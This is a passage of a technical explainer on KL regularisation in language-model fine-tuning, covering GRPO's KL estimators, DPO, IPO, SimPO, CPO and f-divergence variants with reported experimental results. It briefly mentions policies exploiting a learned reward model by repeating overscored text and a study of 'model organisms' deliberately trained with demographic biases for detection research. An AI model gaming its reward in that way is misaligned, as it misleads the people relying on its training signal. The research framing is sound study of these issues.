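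Putting the penalty in the loss causes a similar problem. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales the reward but not the penalty, so the balance between them changes from prompt to prompt. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the responses are correct and 0.22 when one in twenty is. Relative to the reward, the penalty therefore counts less than half as much on the harder prompt. Dropping the division avoids both problems.

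### Samples from an older policy

The derivations so far also assume that the samples come from the current policy. In practice, they often come from an older version, π_old, as in PPO. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 stays non-negative on such samples but no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

The standard remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each sample's contribution by w = π/π_old. PPO already applies this ratio to the advantage, so a penalty inside the reward is corrected automatically, but GRPO's separate penalty is not. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out this omission and replaces k3 with w × k3. Its framework, Regularized Policy Gradient, derives the weights that each form of KL needs on old samples. *DeepSeek-V3.2*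 (2025), which describes a large open-weight model, reports the same change to GRPO.

The new factor fixes more than the age of the samples. Since ∇w = w ∇log π, the product rule gives

∇(w k3) = w (k3 + 1 − δ) ∇log π = w log(π/π_ref) ∇log π.

The δ terms cancel, leaving the correct reverse-KL coefficient for the token. This works even when π_old equals π and w is exactly 1, as long as the software differentiates through w. Differentiating w accounts for how a change in parameters would alter the sampling, which is the part of the gradient that the plain loss leaves out.

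The correction also removes very large updates. Suppose a token had probability 0.02 when the older policy generated it, has 0.01 now, and has 0.5 under the reference model. Plain k3 gives a coefficient of −49, while the corrected version gives 0.5 × (−3.9), or about −2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives these unbounded weights on suppressed tokens as the main reason for the change, because they produce noisy updates that accumulate and degrade later samples. The developers still varied the penalty's strength between domains.

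Importance sampling can mean different things in different papers. Liu and colleagues first convert the loss into a fixed coefficient and then multiply by w. For k3 this leaves w(1 − δ), which corrects for old samples but keeps the forward-KL direction. Their method is right for k2, because differentiating through w would add an unwanted ½(log δ)² to the coefficient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a loss that has k3's value and k2's gradient. According to the paper, k2's gradient is also biased on old samples, but generally less than those of k1 and k3.

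None of these token-level weights fully corrects for a complete response. *A Comedy of Estimators* observes that the exact correction needs the ratio for the whole sequence, which is very noisy for long sequences. If every token is 1 per cent more probable than before, the ratio for a 1,000-token response is about 21,000.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with their framework on mathematics problems with checked answers. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one of their reverse-KL versions had a best score of 52 per cent, compared with 41 for GRPO and 47 for DAPO, a descendant of GRPO without a KL penalty. But their method also used a wider clipping range than the GRPO run and measured the KL from a periodically updated copy of the policy. The results therefore support the method as a whole but provide little evidence about the effect of the missing weight. They also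 don't clearly favour either direction of KL, since a forward-KL version had the best score on the 2024 competition.

### The two placements that fail

Experiments closely match the mathematics on k1 as a loss. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,300 mathematics prompts, automatically checking each answer and its format. They generated eight responses per prompt, used only fresh samples and set β to 0.5, more than ten times GRPO's original value. Even so, the run with k1 as a loss was almost indistinguishable from one with no penalty. With the seven-billion-parameter version, the k1 run matched the unpenalised one at first, then moved further from the reference model late in training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that the useless term adds to each update.

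Tang and Munos saw the same drift in a much simpler setting, where the policy was a table of probabilities over 100 options. They started the policy away from the reference and trained it only to reduce the KL, but the KL went up when they used k1 as a loss.

*A Comedy of Estimators* tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, with rewards for correct answers and four values of β from 0.05 to 1. With k1 as a loss, training was unstable at some of these values for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which covers models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, the estimated KL became strongly negative and the gradients grew out of control.

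Using k1 as a loss should be harmful when the samples come from an older policy. Its average gradient is then Σ π_old ∇log π, which no longer sums to zero, and minimising the loss increases the KL between the older policy and the current one. This may be why *A Comedy of Estimators* found worse instability when training used several smaller batches from each round of generated responses.

k3 in the reward did even worse. Both models collapsed, partly or completely, at every value of β. The paper attributes this to high bias and variance, and the reversed sign for suppressed tokens offers a more specific explanation. If a penalty makes rare tokens rarer and then punishes them more for it, a smaller β can only slow the process down.

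### GRPO's penalty against the correct gradient

It is less clear whether using k3 as a loss is a serious mistake, because it trains stably. When Tang and Munos added rewards to their 100-option problem, taking more samples brought the policy closer to the reverse-KL optimum with the correct gradient, but not with k3 as a loss. The policy trained with k3 was converging on the forward-KL optimum instead.

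The difference mostly disappeared when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the 7,500 MATH training prompts, again with checked answers. At β = 0.001, k3 as a loss and the correct token coefficient gave similar curves of reward against KL. They suggest that the policy had stayed so close to the reference model that the two directions of KL were nearly equal. The coefficients do nearly agree when a token's probability has changed little. If it has risen from 0.50 to 0.55, the correct coefficient is 0.095 and k3's is 0.091.

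To test a large KL, they trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model using only the divergence, without a reward. The token-level k3 loss made little progress, while the correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL. Including each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster, and adding baselines to reduce noise helped further. This is good evidence that the choice of gradient matters when the models are far apart, but training with a reward usually starts with the policy and reference model identical.

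Liu and colleagues compared k2 and k3 as losses at β = 0.5. The k2 runs stayed closer to the reference model and had less variable rewards, as the theory predicts. The benchmark scores, in per cent, give less reason to prefer k2:

| Model or penalty | 1.5B, mathematics | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No penalty | 31.3 | 41.4 | 54.1 |
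| k1 as a loss | 30.9 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 as a loss | 24.0 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 as a loss | 24.1 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

At this β, both working penalties held the models back substantially and the weaker one did slightly better, so enforcing a penalty correctly doesn't help when it is too strong for the task.

*A Comedy of Estimators* found the opposite ranking with k1 in the reward, which also accounts for later tokens. After 250 training steps at β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6 per cent higher in relative terms than with k3 as a loss on two mathematics test sets, and 19 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's relative gains were 16 per cent in mathematics and 4 per cent on the science questions. The correct gradient gave better results with both models, but the large out-of-domain advantage may be specific to Qwen.

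In a further Qwen experiment at β = 0.1, the researchers put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing half of the gradient. This outperformed k3 in the loss alone and gave the best results on the science questions, while k1 in the reward was best in mathematics. Since k3 worked well once its gradient was complete, the estimator itself was not the problem.

It's still unclear how a better gradient leads to better answers. The researchers found that during training, using k3 as a loss kept the forward KL lower, while using k1 in the reward resulted in lower entropy. They concluded that neither measurement directly explained the difference in performance.

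Part of the difference could come from how strongly the penalties restrain the policy. Liu and colleagues and *A Comedy of Estimators* both compare penalties at the same β, but how much a given β restrains the policy depends on the estimator and its placement. Weaker penalties generally scored better in both studies, so a method could score better just by restraining the policy less. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at the same KL and found little difference, although their β of 0.001 was 50 times smaller than the smallest that *A Comedy of Estimators* used with fresh samples. None of these papers made the same comparison after long training with a reward, when the policy has moved far from the reference model.

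*A Comedy of Estimators* also tested asynchronous training, in which the policy keeps updating while older copies generate responses. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, with asynchrony settings of 5, 10 and 20 and β = 0.005. Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, even though all four forms of the penalty give biased gradients on old samples. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at a setting of 10, and k1 in the reward again gave the better final scores. In a separate test with fresh samples, where the task was to predict the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty worked best. The main benefit of the penalty in these experiments was therefore stability when samples were old.

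All the reward-based language-model experiments here used verifiable rewards. With a learned reward model, a policy can gain reward by repeating text that the reward model scores too highly. k3 as a loss is weakest in this case because its downward push on any token is capped at β. The correct gradient might therefore matter more in preference training, but this is a prediction from the formula that these experiments don't test.

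The papers agree that k1 should never be a loss and that k3 as a loss does not implement the intended reverse-KL penalty. Tang and Munos call the common implementation a bug, while Liu and colleagues allow that its weaker restraint could sometimes be useful. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, finds that nearly every GRPO implementation still gets the penalty wrong. It recommends putting the penalty in the reward until software libraries adopt the importance-weighted k3, and stating the estimator and its placement alongside any results. Many teams can move the penalty into the reward just by changing a setting, since the popular libraries verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL already support k1 there.

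## The reference model inside DPO and related losses

DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training, so it has no KL estimate to add to a reward or a loss. The reference model enters the loss through the formula for the optimal policy. This makes DPO simpler to run and means it needs less compute, but the reference model restrains the policy less than one would expect from the formula. The loss constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios, each taken between the policy and the reference, and this constraint weakens when the labels almost always favour the same response in a pair.

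### From the optimal policy to a loss

The best policy under a KL penalty is π* = π_ref exp(r/β) / Z. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over all possible responses, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so β log Z cancels. In the three-response example with β = 1, log Z is 0.77, and the log-ratios of A, B and C under the optimal policy are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, each 0.77 below its true reward of 0, 1 or 2. The difference between C and B is still 1, so the chance that a judge prefers C to B is still 0.73.

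DPO then replaces π* with the policy in training. Writing s for the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), the loss for one pair is

−log σ(s_preferred − s_rejected).

The DPO loss is the usual loss for a reward model, except that the scores come from the language model's own probabilities. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) confirm in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and KL-penalised reward maximisation have the same optimal policy if the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences correctly. But Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not throughout training, which they think is why it overfits more easily than PPO.

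### What β does to the coefficient

In this notation, DPO's coefficients are ±β σ(s_rejected − s_preferred), with the plus sign for the preferred response. Suppose β = 0.1. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the coefficients are ±0.05. When the log-ratios reach +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and the coefficients shrink to ±0.1 × σ(−0.5), or about ±0.038. If the policy instead moves the wrong way, to log-ratios of −3 and +2, the coefficients grow to about ±0.062.

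Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting, so that every pair had the same weight throughout training, could cause the language model to degenerate.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the β that weights the KL penalty reappears in DPO as a scale on the gap between the two log-ratios. It affects training quite differently there. In the penalised objective, a larger β strengthens the pull back towards the reference model. In DPO, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the initial gradient coefficient five times as large, at 0.25, but the coefficient then falls faster as the gap grows. Both settings have a coefficient of 0.038 at a gap of 5, and at a gap of 10 the coefficient is 0.003 for β = 0.5 and 0.027 for β = 0.1. A small β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model, because its weaker push lasts longer.

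For a given label, DPO's coefficients never change sign, so only conflicting labels can reverse the direction of the update. If 80 per cent of judges prefer one response and the dataset reflects that proportion, the average coefficient for that response is β(0.8 − σ(s₁ − s₂)), where s₁ is its implicit reward and s₂ is the other's. The average reaches zero when the implicit rewards predict the 80 per cent preference rate. At β = 0.1, this happens after training has multiplied the preferred response's odds relative to the other by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

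### IPO sets a finite target

When every label for a pair agrees, that balance disappears. Under the Bradley-Terry model, predicting a preference with certainty requires an infinite reward difference, which outweighs any β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the optimal policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of β. Small samples of labels are often unanimous, even though real preferences seldom are. Three judges who each favour a response with probability 0.8 will all choose it about half the time, and a pair with only one judgement is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that methods with a separate reward model suffer less from this than DPO does, because in practice the reward model underfits, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty keeps some effect.

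Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), keeps the KL penalty but changes the reward. DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of being preferred, and on that scale going from 99 to 99.9 per cent is worth slightly more than going from 50 to 90. IPO maximises the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. With τ for the penalty's weight and h for the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, the loss for one pair is

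(h − 1/(2τ))².

In IPO, the preferred response's coefficient is 1/τ − 2h. At τ = 0.1 it starts at 10, falls to zero when h reaches 5, and is −4 when h reaches 7. The large scale matters little, since developers tune the learning rate to suit it. In the earlier example, with log-ratios of +2 and −3, h is exactly 5, so IPO's coefficient is zero, while DPO's is still three-quarters of its original size. IPO therefore restores the change of sign that DPO lacks. Even if the label is certain, IPO training aims to change the odds by a factor of no more than e⁵, or about 148.

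That limit can be too tight. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) in log-odds, a policy that fits the IPO loss perfectly still favours the rejected response.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small problems with a handful of options. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) later compared it with DPO on chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, tuning each method separately. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own and the score corrects for length, IPO's win rate was 3 to 7 points below DPO's in all four setups. DPO can in theory overfit to deterministic preference labels, but this was probably not the main limit on performance in those runs.

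### Both responses can lose probability

DPO and IPO share a larger weakness in their regularisation. Both control the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, but not how far either probability moves from the reference model's, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes.

Suppose the training data for the running example contain a single pair, in which C beats B. Compare two policies:

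| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Second | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Both policies make C three times as likely as B, so their DPO losses are identical. But the second policy has reduced the probability of both B and C and almost always gives A, the worst response. KL-penalised reward maximisation averages over the policy's own responses, so it would distinguish the two policies, scoring the first 0.63 and the second −0.31 at β = 1.

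A second pair in which C beats A would fix this example, but no dataset compares all the responses a language model could give. According to Raheja and Pochhi's summary of the theory, methods that learn from fixed pairs need data covering whatever any policy might produce, while methods that sample as they train need to cover only what the optimal policy produces. HyPO, a hybrid method, keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh samples.

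In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss falls but the preferred responses become less probable. This cannot happen when training on a single pair if each response has its own adjustable score. A DPO step would then raise the preferred response's score, lower the rejected response's score by the same amount and leave other scores unchanged, so the preferred response could only become more probable. But responses in a neural network share parameters, so the step can change other responses' scores too.

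The mechanism shows up even with one-word answers. A language model scores each next token by taking the dot product of a vector for the token and a vector for the context. If the token vectors are held fixed, DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. In a simple example, each vector has one number for affirmation and one for emphasis: (−1, 0) for "No", (−1.2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the difference is (0.2, −1). Moving the context vector by that amount changes the scores by −0.2 for "No", −1.24 for "Never" and +0.2 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended. But the negative meaning they share cancels out of the update, and "No" loses probability to "Yes" unless "Never" was already fairly likely.

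Razin and colleagues saw this happen in three real models, which they trained with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
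| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

The shift in the third row is harmless, since "yes" in lower case means the same thing. Some of the others reverse the meaning, and these occurred when the two answers were similar. IPO produced similar results, so a finite target for the gap doesn't prevent displacement.

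For longer responses, they derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes at each token. They then trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated chat responses. As predicted, the higher a group's similarity score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the least similar group that probability rose. The number of edits separating the two responses, an earlier explanation, was almost no use for predicting these changes.

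In the most worrying result, training models to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another, and some of the lost probability went to responses that complied. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a supervised term, which directly rewards the preferred response's probability, also raised it, but by less. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement may often be benign in general instruction tuning, where DPO has a good record.

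This problem is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell sharply on both training and test data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven studies that report the problem and tries to fix it by changing the divergence behind the loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls it a critical issue for this family of methods.

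There is less agreement on discarding similar pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs and schedules them in a curriculum. On LLaMA-3-8B trained with UltraFeedback, this outperformed DPO with a supervised term. The test measured general chat quality, so it doesn't contradict the refusal result, where similar pairs did obvious damage.

### Losses without a reference model

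In the DPO loss, the reference model contributes one constant per pair, the log-odds it gives the preferred response over the rejected one. Some methods leave this constant out. Suppose β = 0.1 and the starting model favours the rejected response by a log-odds of 20, which can easily happen with long texts. At the start of training, DPO's gradient coefficient for this pair is 0.05, as for any other pair. Without the reference, it is 0.088, but only 0.012 for a pair in which the starting model favours the preferred response by 20. Training without the reference therefore concentrates on pairs in which the model gives the rejected response a higher probability.

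DPO trains the policy to raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one relative to the reference model, so it can fit a pair even when the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. Meng and colleagues found that among training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half still had a lower average log-probability per token for the preferred response than for the rejected one.

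Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, dropped the reference model for machine translation and put a supervised term in its place. Their loss, known as CPO, is

−log σ(β log π(preferred) − β log π(rejected)) − log π(preferred).

The supervised term adds 1 to the preferred response's coefficient. At β = 0.1, that coefficient lies between 1 and 1.1, while the rejected response's lies between −0.1 and 0. Training therefore mainly imitates the preferred text, which strongly guards against displacement. Xu and colleagues derive the term from a limit on the KL divergence between the distribution of preferred translations and the policy, so in effect the policy is kept close to good data instead of to a reference model.

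Their justification for the rest of the loss is less convincing. They prove that this part is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the DPO loss, but only when the reference model is already the ideal policy. Developers normally use the starting model as the reference, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

The translation experiments started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, and used KIWI-XXL, a learned metric, to score translations out of English. CPO raised the score from 82.7 to 85.7, while DPO lowered it to 82.1 and supervised training on the preferred translations lowered it to 82.4. KIWI-XXL had also helped to choose the preferred translations, but bilingual raters agreed that CPO improved Chinese-to-English output, giving it an average of 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 4.86 for the starting model. The best scores required both parts of the CPO loss, and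 adding the supervised term to ordinary DPO also brought significant gains, so these experiments don't show that dropping the reference model improved quality.

Meng and colleagues' SimPO has neither a reference model nor a supervised term. Its implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and its loss is −log σ(s_preferred − s_rejected − γ), where γ is a target margin. Raheja and Pochhi class the margin as SimPO's form of regularisation, but it doesn't restrain the policy. When the two implicit rewards are equal, a margin of 1 raises the σ factor in the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.73, so the push to separate the responses is stronger and lasts longer. IPO's push reverses once the gap between the responses exceeds its margin, whereas SimPO's margin only delays the point at which the push fades. In the experiments, larger margins lowered the probability of preferred responses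 and, past some point, output quality.

Without a reference model in the loss, something else has to keep SimPO's policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues credit a low learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of language models to retain what they have learned. They measured a fairly small KL divergence from the starting model on held-out preferred responses, but they warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates. Early stopping can also restrain the policy without a reference model, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention it as a standard remedy for DPO's overfitting.

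SimPO nevertheless had the highest length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, here in per cent:

| Method | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

Removing the reference model did not produce the gain. When Meng and colleagues also removed the averaging over tokens, the two Mistral scores fell to 11.9 and 19.1, well below DPO's. CPO, whose preference term also lacks averaging, trailed DPO on these chat tasks too, despite its success in translation.

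Removing the reference model saves a modest amount of compute. SimPO cut running time by about 20 per cent and peak memory by about 10 per cent compared with a standard DPO implementation. Since DPO's training pairs are fixed, a developer can compute the reference probabilities once before training, which removes the memory difference.

### Testing the KL explanation for DPO

DPO often changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, and the obvious explanation is its implicit KL penalty. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested this explanation on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can try out methods for detecting it. The paper used versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to show demographic biases when answering multiple-choice medical questions, such as choosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient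 is a woman. Among the models that learned their bias properly, those trained with DPO kept more of the original medical accuracy than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers then added an explicit reverse-KL penalty, weighted at 0.1, to supervised fine-tuning. If the KL were responsible for DPO's advantage, the penalty should have closed much of the gap. Measured as a fraction of the original model's accuracy, it changed the result by +0.015, +0.002 and −0.009 on the three biases, while DPO's advantage was between 0.09 and 0.12. The penalty did make training more reliable on two of the biases, where three runs succeeded instead of one.

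This evidence against the simple KL explanation is not strong. For two of the biases, the comparison rests on a single successful configuration of plain supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers tried only one penalty weight. The training responses also contained only answer choices, and a penalty computed on those few tokens does little to protect the step-by-step reasoning requested at test time.

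Their DPO loss was also modified, with a supervised term weighted at 0.5 added to a preference loss with β = 0.05. At the start of training, the preference loss gives the preferred response a coefficient of only 0.025, so on such short answers the supervised term probably supplied most of the pressure to raise that response's probability. Without that term, the share of trigger questions that drew the biased answer fell from 63 to 17 per cent for the age bias and from 65 to 17 per cent for the race bias. At higher learning rates the models repeated a single token or stopped after a few words, and on the race bias 70 per cent of responses contained no readable answer. The implicit reference penalty was present in all of these runs and did not prevent the collapse.

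A simpler explanation for DPO's advantage is the learning rate. The supervised runs used rates from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the DPO runs mostly used rates about ten times lower. Smaller steps alone could preserve more of the original model, and the experiment did not separate their effect from that of the loss.

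## Replacing KL with another divergence

The logarithm in the KL penalty and in DPO's implicit reward comes from using reverse KL as the divergence. Other divergences replace the logarithm with a different function. Some mainly stop a response from becoming far too common, while others mainly stop it from disappearing.

### The general gradient coefficient

Write u for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so that u = 2 means the response is twice as likely as under the reference model. An f-divergence averages some function f of this ratio over the reference model's samples:

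D_f = Σ π_ref(y|x) f(u).

The function f must be convex (curving upwards), with f(1) = 0 so that the divergence is zero when the two models agree. With f(u) = u log u, the sum becomes Σ π log u, which is reverse KL. Forward KL uses −log u, and the χ² (chi-squared) divergence uses ½(u − 1)². The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically, uses u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2).

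Only π depends on the parameters, so differentiating π_ref f(π/π_ref) gives f′(u)∇π, where f′ is the slope of f. Since ∇π = π∇log π, maximising the average reward minus β times D_f gives the gradient coefficient

r(x, y) − β f′(u).

Adding a constant to f′ does not change the expected policy gradient, for the same reason that adding a baseline does not. The table therefore shifts each f′ to be zero at u = 1.

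| Divergence | Restoring term | u = 90 | u = 2 | u = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u | 4.5 | 0.69 | −3.9 |
| Forward KL | 1 − 1/u | 0.99 | 0.5 | −49 |
| χ² | u − 1 | 89 | 1 | −0.98 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.68 | 0.29 | −3.2 |

The χ² penalty is by far the strongest against over-weighting. At β = 0.1, it subtracts 8.9 from the coefficient of a response that has become 90 times as likely, while reverse KL subtracts 0.45 and forward KL only 0.1. Forward KL, like GRPO's k3 loss, can never subtract more than β, and Jensen-Shannon can never subtract more than 0.69β, so neither divergence does much about a response that the reward model scores far too highly.

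Of the four divergences, forward KL protects most strongly against forgetting. Its upward push on a suppressed response has no limit, whereas χ² never adds more than β. The policy samples a response with probability π, so the average push is the value in the table times π. As π approaches zero, this product shrinks to zero for the other three divergences, but for forward KL its size approaches π_ref. This is because minimising the forward-KL penalty amounts to supervised training on samples from the reference model, which keep including the response however rarely the policy gives it.

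Training settles when r − βf′(u) is the same for every response. Under χ², this makes u rise in a straight line with the reward, while under reverse KL it rises exponentially. The three-response example then has these optimal policies:

| Penalty | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 1.21 |
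| χ², β = 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Jensen-Shannon, β = 1 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 1.69 |
| Jensen-Shannon, β = 2 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1.19 |

Jensen-Shannon appears to restrain the policy too weakly at β = 1 only because its restoring term is half as steep as the others near u = 1. With β doubled, its optimum is close to forward KL's, and its average reward lies between those of the two KLs. The same β can therefore restrain the policy by very different amounts under different divergences, which complicates most experiments that compare them.

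### f-DPO

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to other divergences. At the optimum, the reward equals βf′(u) plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss for one pair is therefore

−log σ(βf′(u_preferred) − βf′(u_rejected)).

This requires every response to have a positive probability under the reference model, and f′ must meet two conditions. It must be invertible, so that each reward corresponds to a single value of u, and it must be undefined at u = 0. If f′(0) is finite, the optimal policy may give a response zero probability, and the policy can then no longer be used to determine how low that response's reward was. The χ² divergence does not meet the second condition. In the three-response example, it makes A's probability reach zero at β = 0.5 and stay there for every smaller β. Reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon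 meet both conditions, as does the α-divergence, a family that runs from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

The first experiments used GPT-2-large to write film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Reverse KL gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest, with Jensen-Shannon in between. The f-DPO models also achieved higher reward than PPO at a given divergence, even though PPO trained on the true reward.

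Wang and colleagues found that PPO was unstable when the reward included the forward-KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty, and they attribute this to large fluctuations in the penalty. Their printed formula suggests another cause, because it subtracts βf(u) from the reward instead of βf′(u). For forward KL, f(u) is −log u, so code that followed this formula would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.

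They then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. Accuracy appears to mean how often the trained model ranks a pair of responses correctly, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between responses to the same prompt, and distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are unique.

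| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between alignment and diversity. But forward KL's accuracy is barely above chance, so the model's outputs may be varied only because it has hardly learned the preferences.

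A later retest supports this reading. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, trained the same size of Pythia model on the same dataset, with identical hyperparameters for every loss. GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's preferred responses. (The entropy figures are on a different scale from those above.)

| Model | Win rate (%) | Entropy |
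|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 33.5 | 3.51 |
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | 48.5 | 2.80 |
| α = 0.1 | 47.5 | 3.13 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 52.0 | 2.72 |
| Forward KL | 34.5 | 3.35 |
| χ² combined with KL | 53.5 | 2.37 |

The forward-KL model's win rate was only one percentage point higher than that of the model it started from. Jensen-Shannon beat ordinary DPO but had lower entropy, which contradicts the ordering Wang and colleagues found.

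The form of the loss may explain part of forward KL's failure. In f-DPO, each response's coefficient gains a factor of u f″(u), where f″ is the slope of f′. This factor is 1 for reverse KL and 1/u for forward KL. If the preferred response has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved, the forward-KL loss pushes the rejected response down four times as hard as the preferred one up.

Switching DPO to forward KL worsens the problem of both responses losing probability. Of the two policies described earlier with identical DPO losses, the good one gives C 60 per cent of the time and the bad one gives A, the worst response, 96 per cent of the time. At β = 1, the forward-KL version has a reward gap of 1.3 for the good policy and 26.7 for the bad one, so its loss is much lower for the bad policy. A forward-KL penalty protects a model from forgetting when the trainer applies it across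 all the reference model's responses, but not when it enters the loss only through the two responses in a pair.

### χPO and the transfer of a reward model

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL is the wrong measure of distance when the reward comes from a fixed set of preferences. A reward model trained on the reference model's responses is accurate on average for such responses. Successful optimisation depends on how much of that accuracy carries over to the new policy.

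Let e(y) be the reward model's error on a response. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on averages of products, the policy's average error satisfies

Σ π|e| = Σ π_ref u|e| ≤ √(Σ π_ref u²) × √(Σ π_ref e²).

The last factor is the typical error on the reference model's own responses, and more data can reduce this error. The factor before it equals √(1 + 2D), where D is the χ² divergence of the policy from the reference model, so D limits how much the error can grow when the policy changes.

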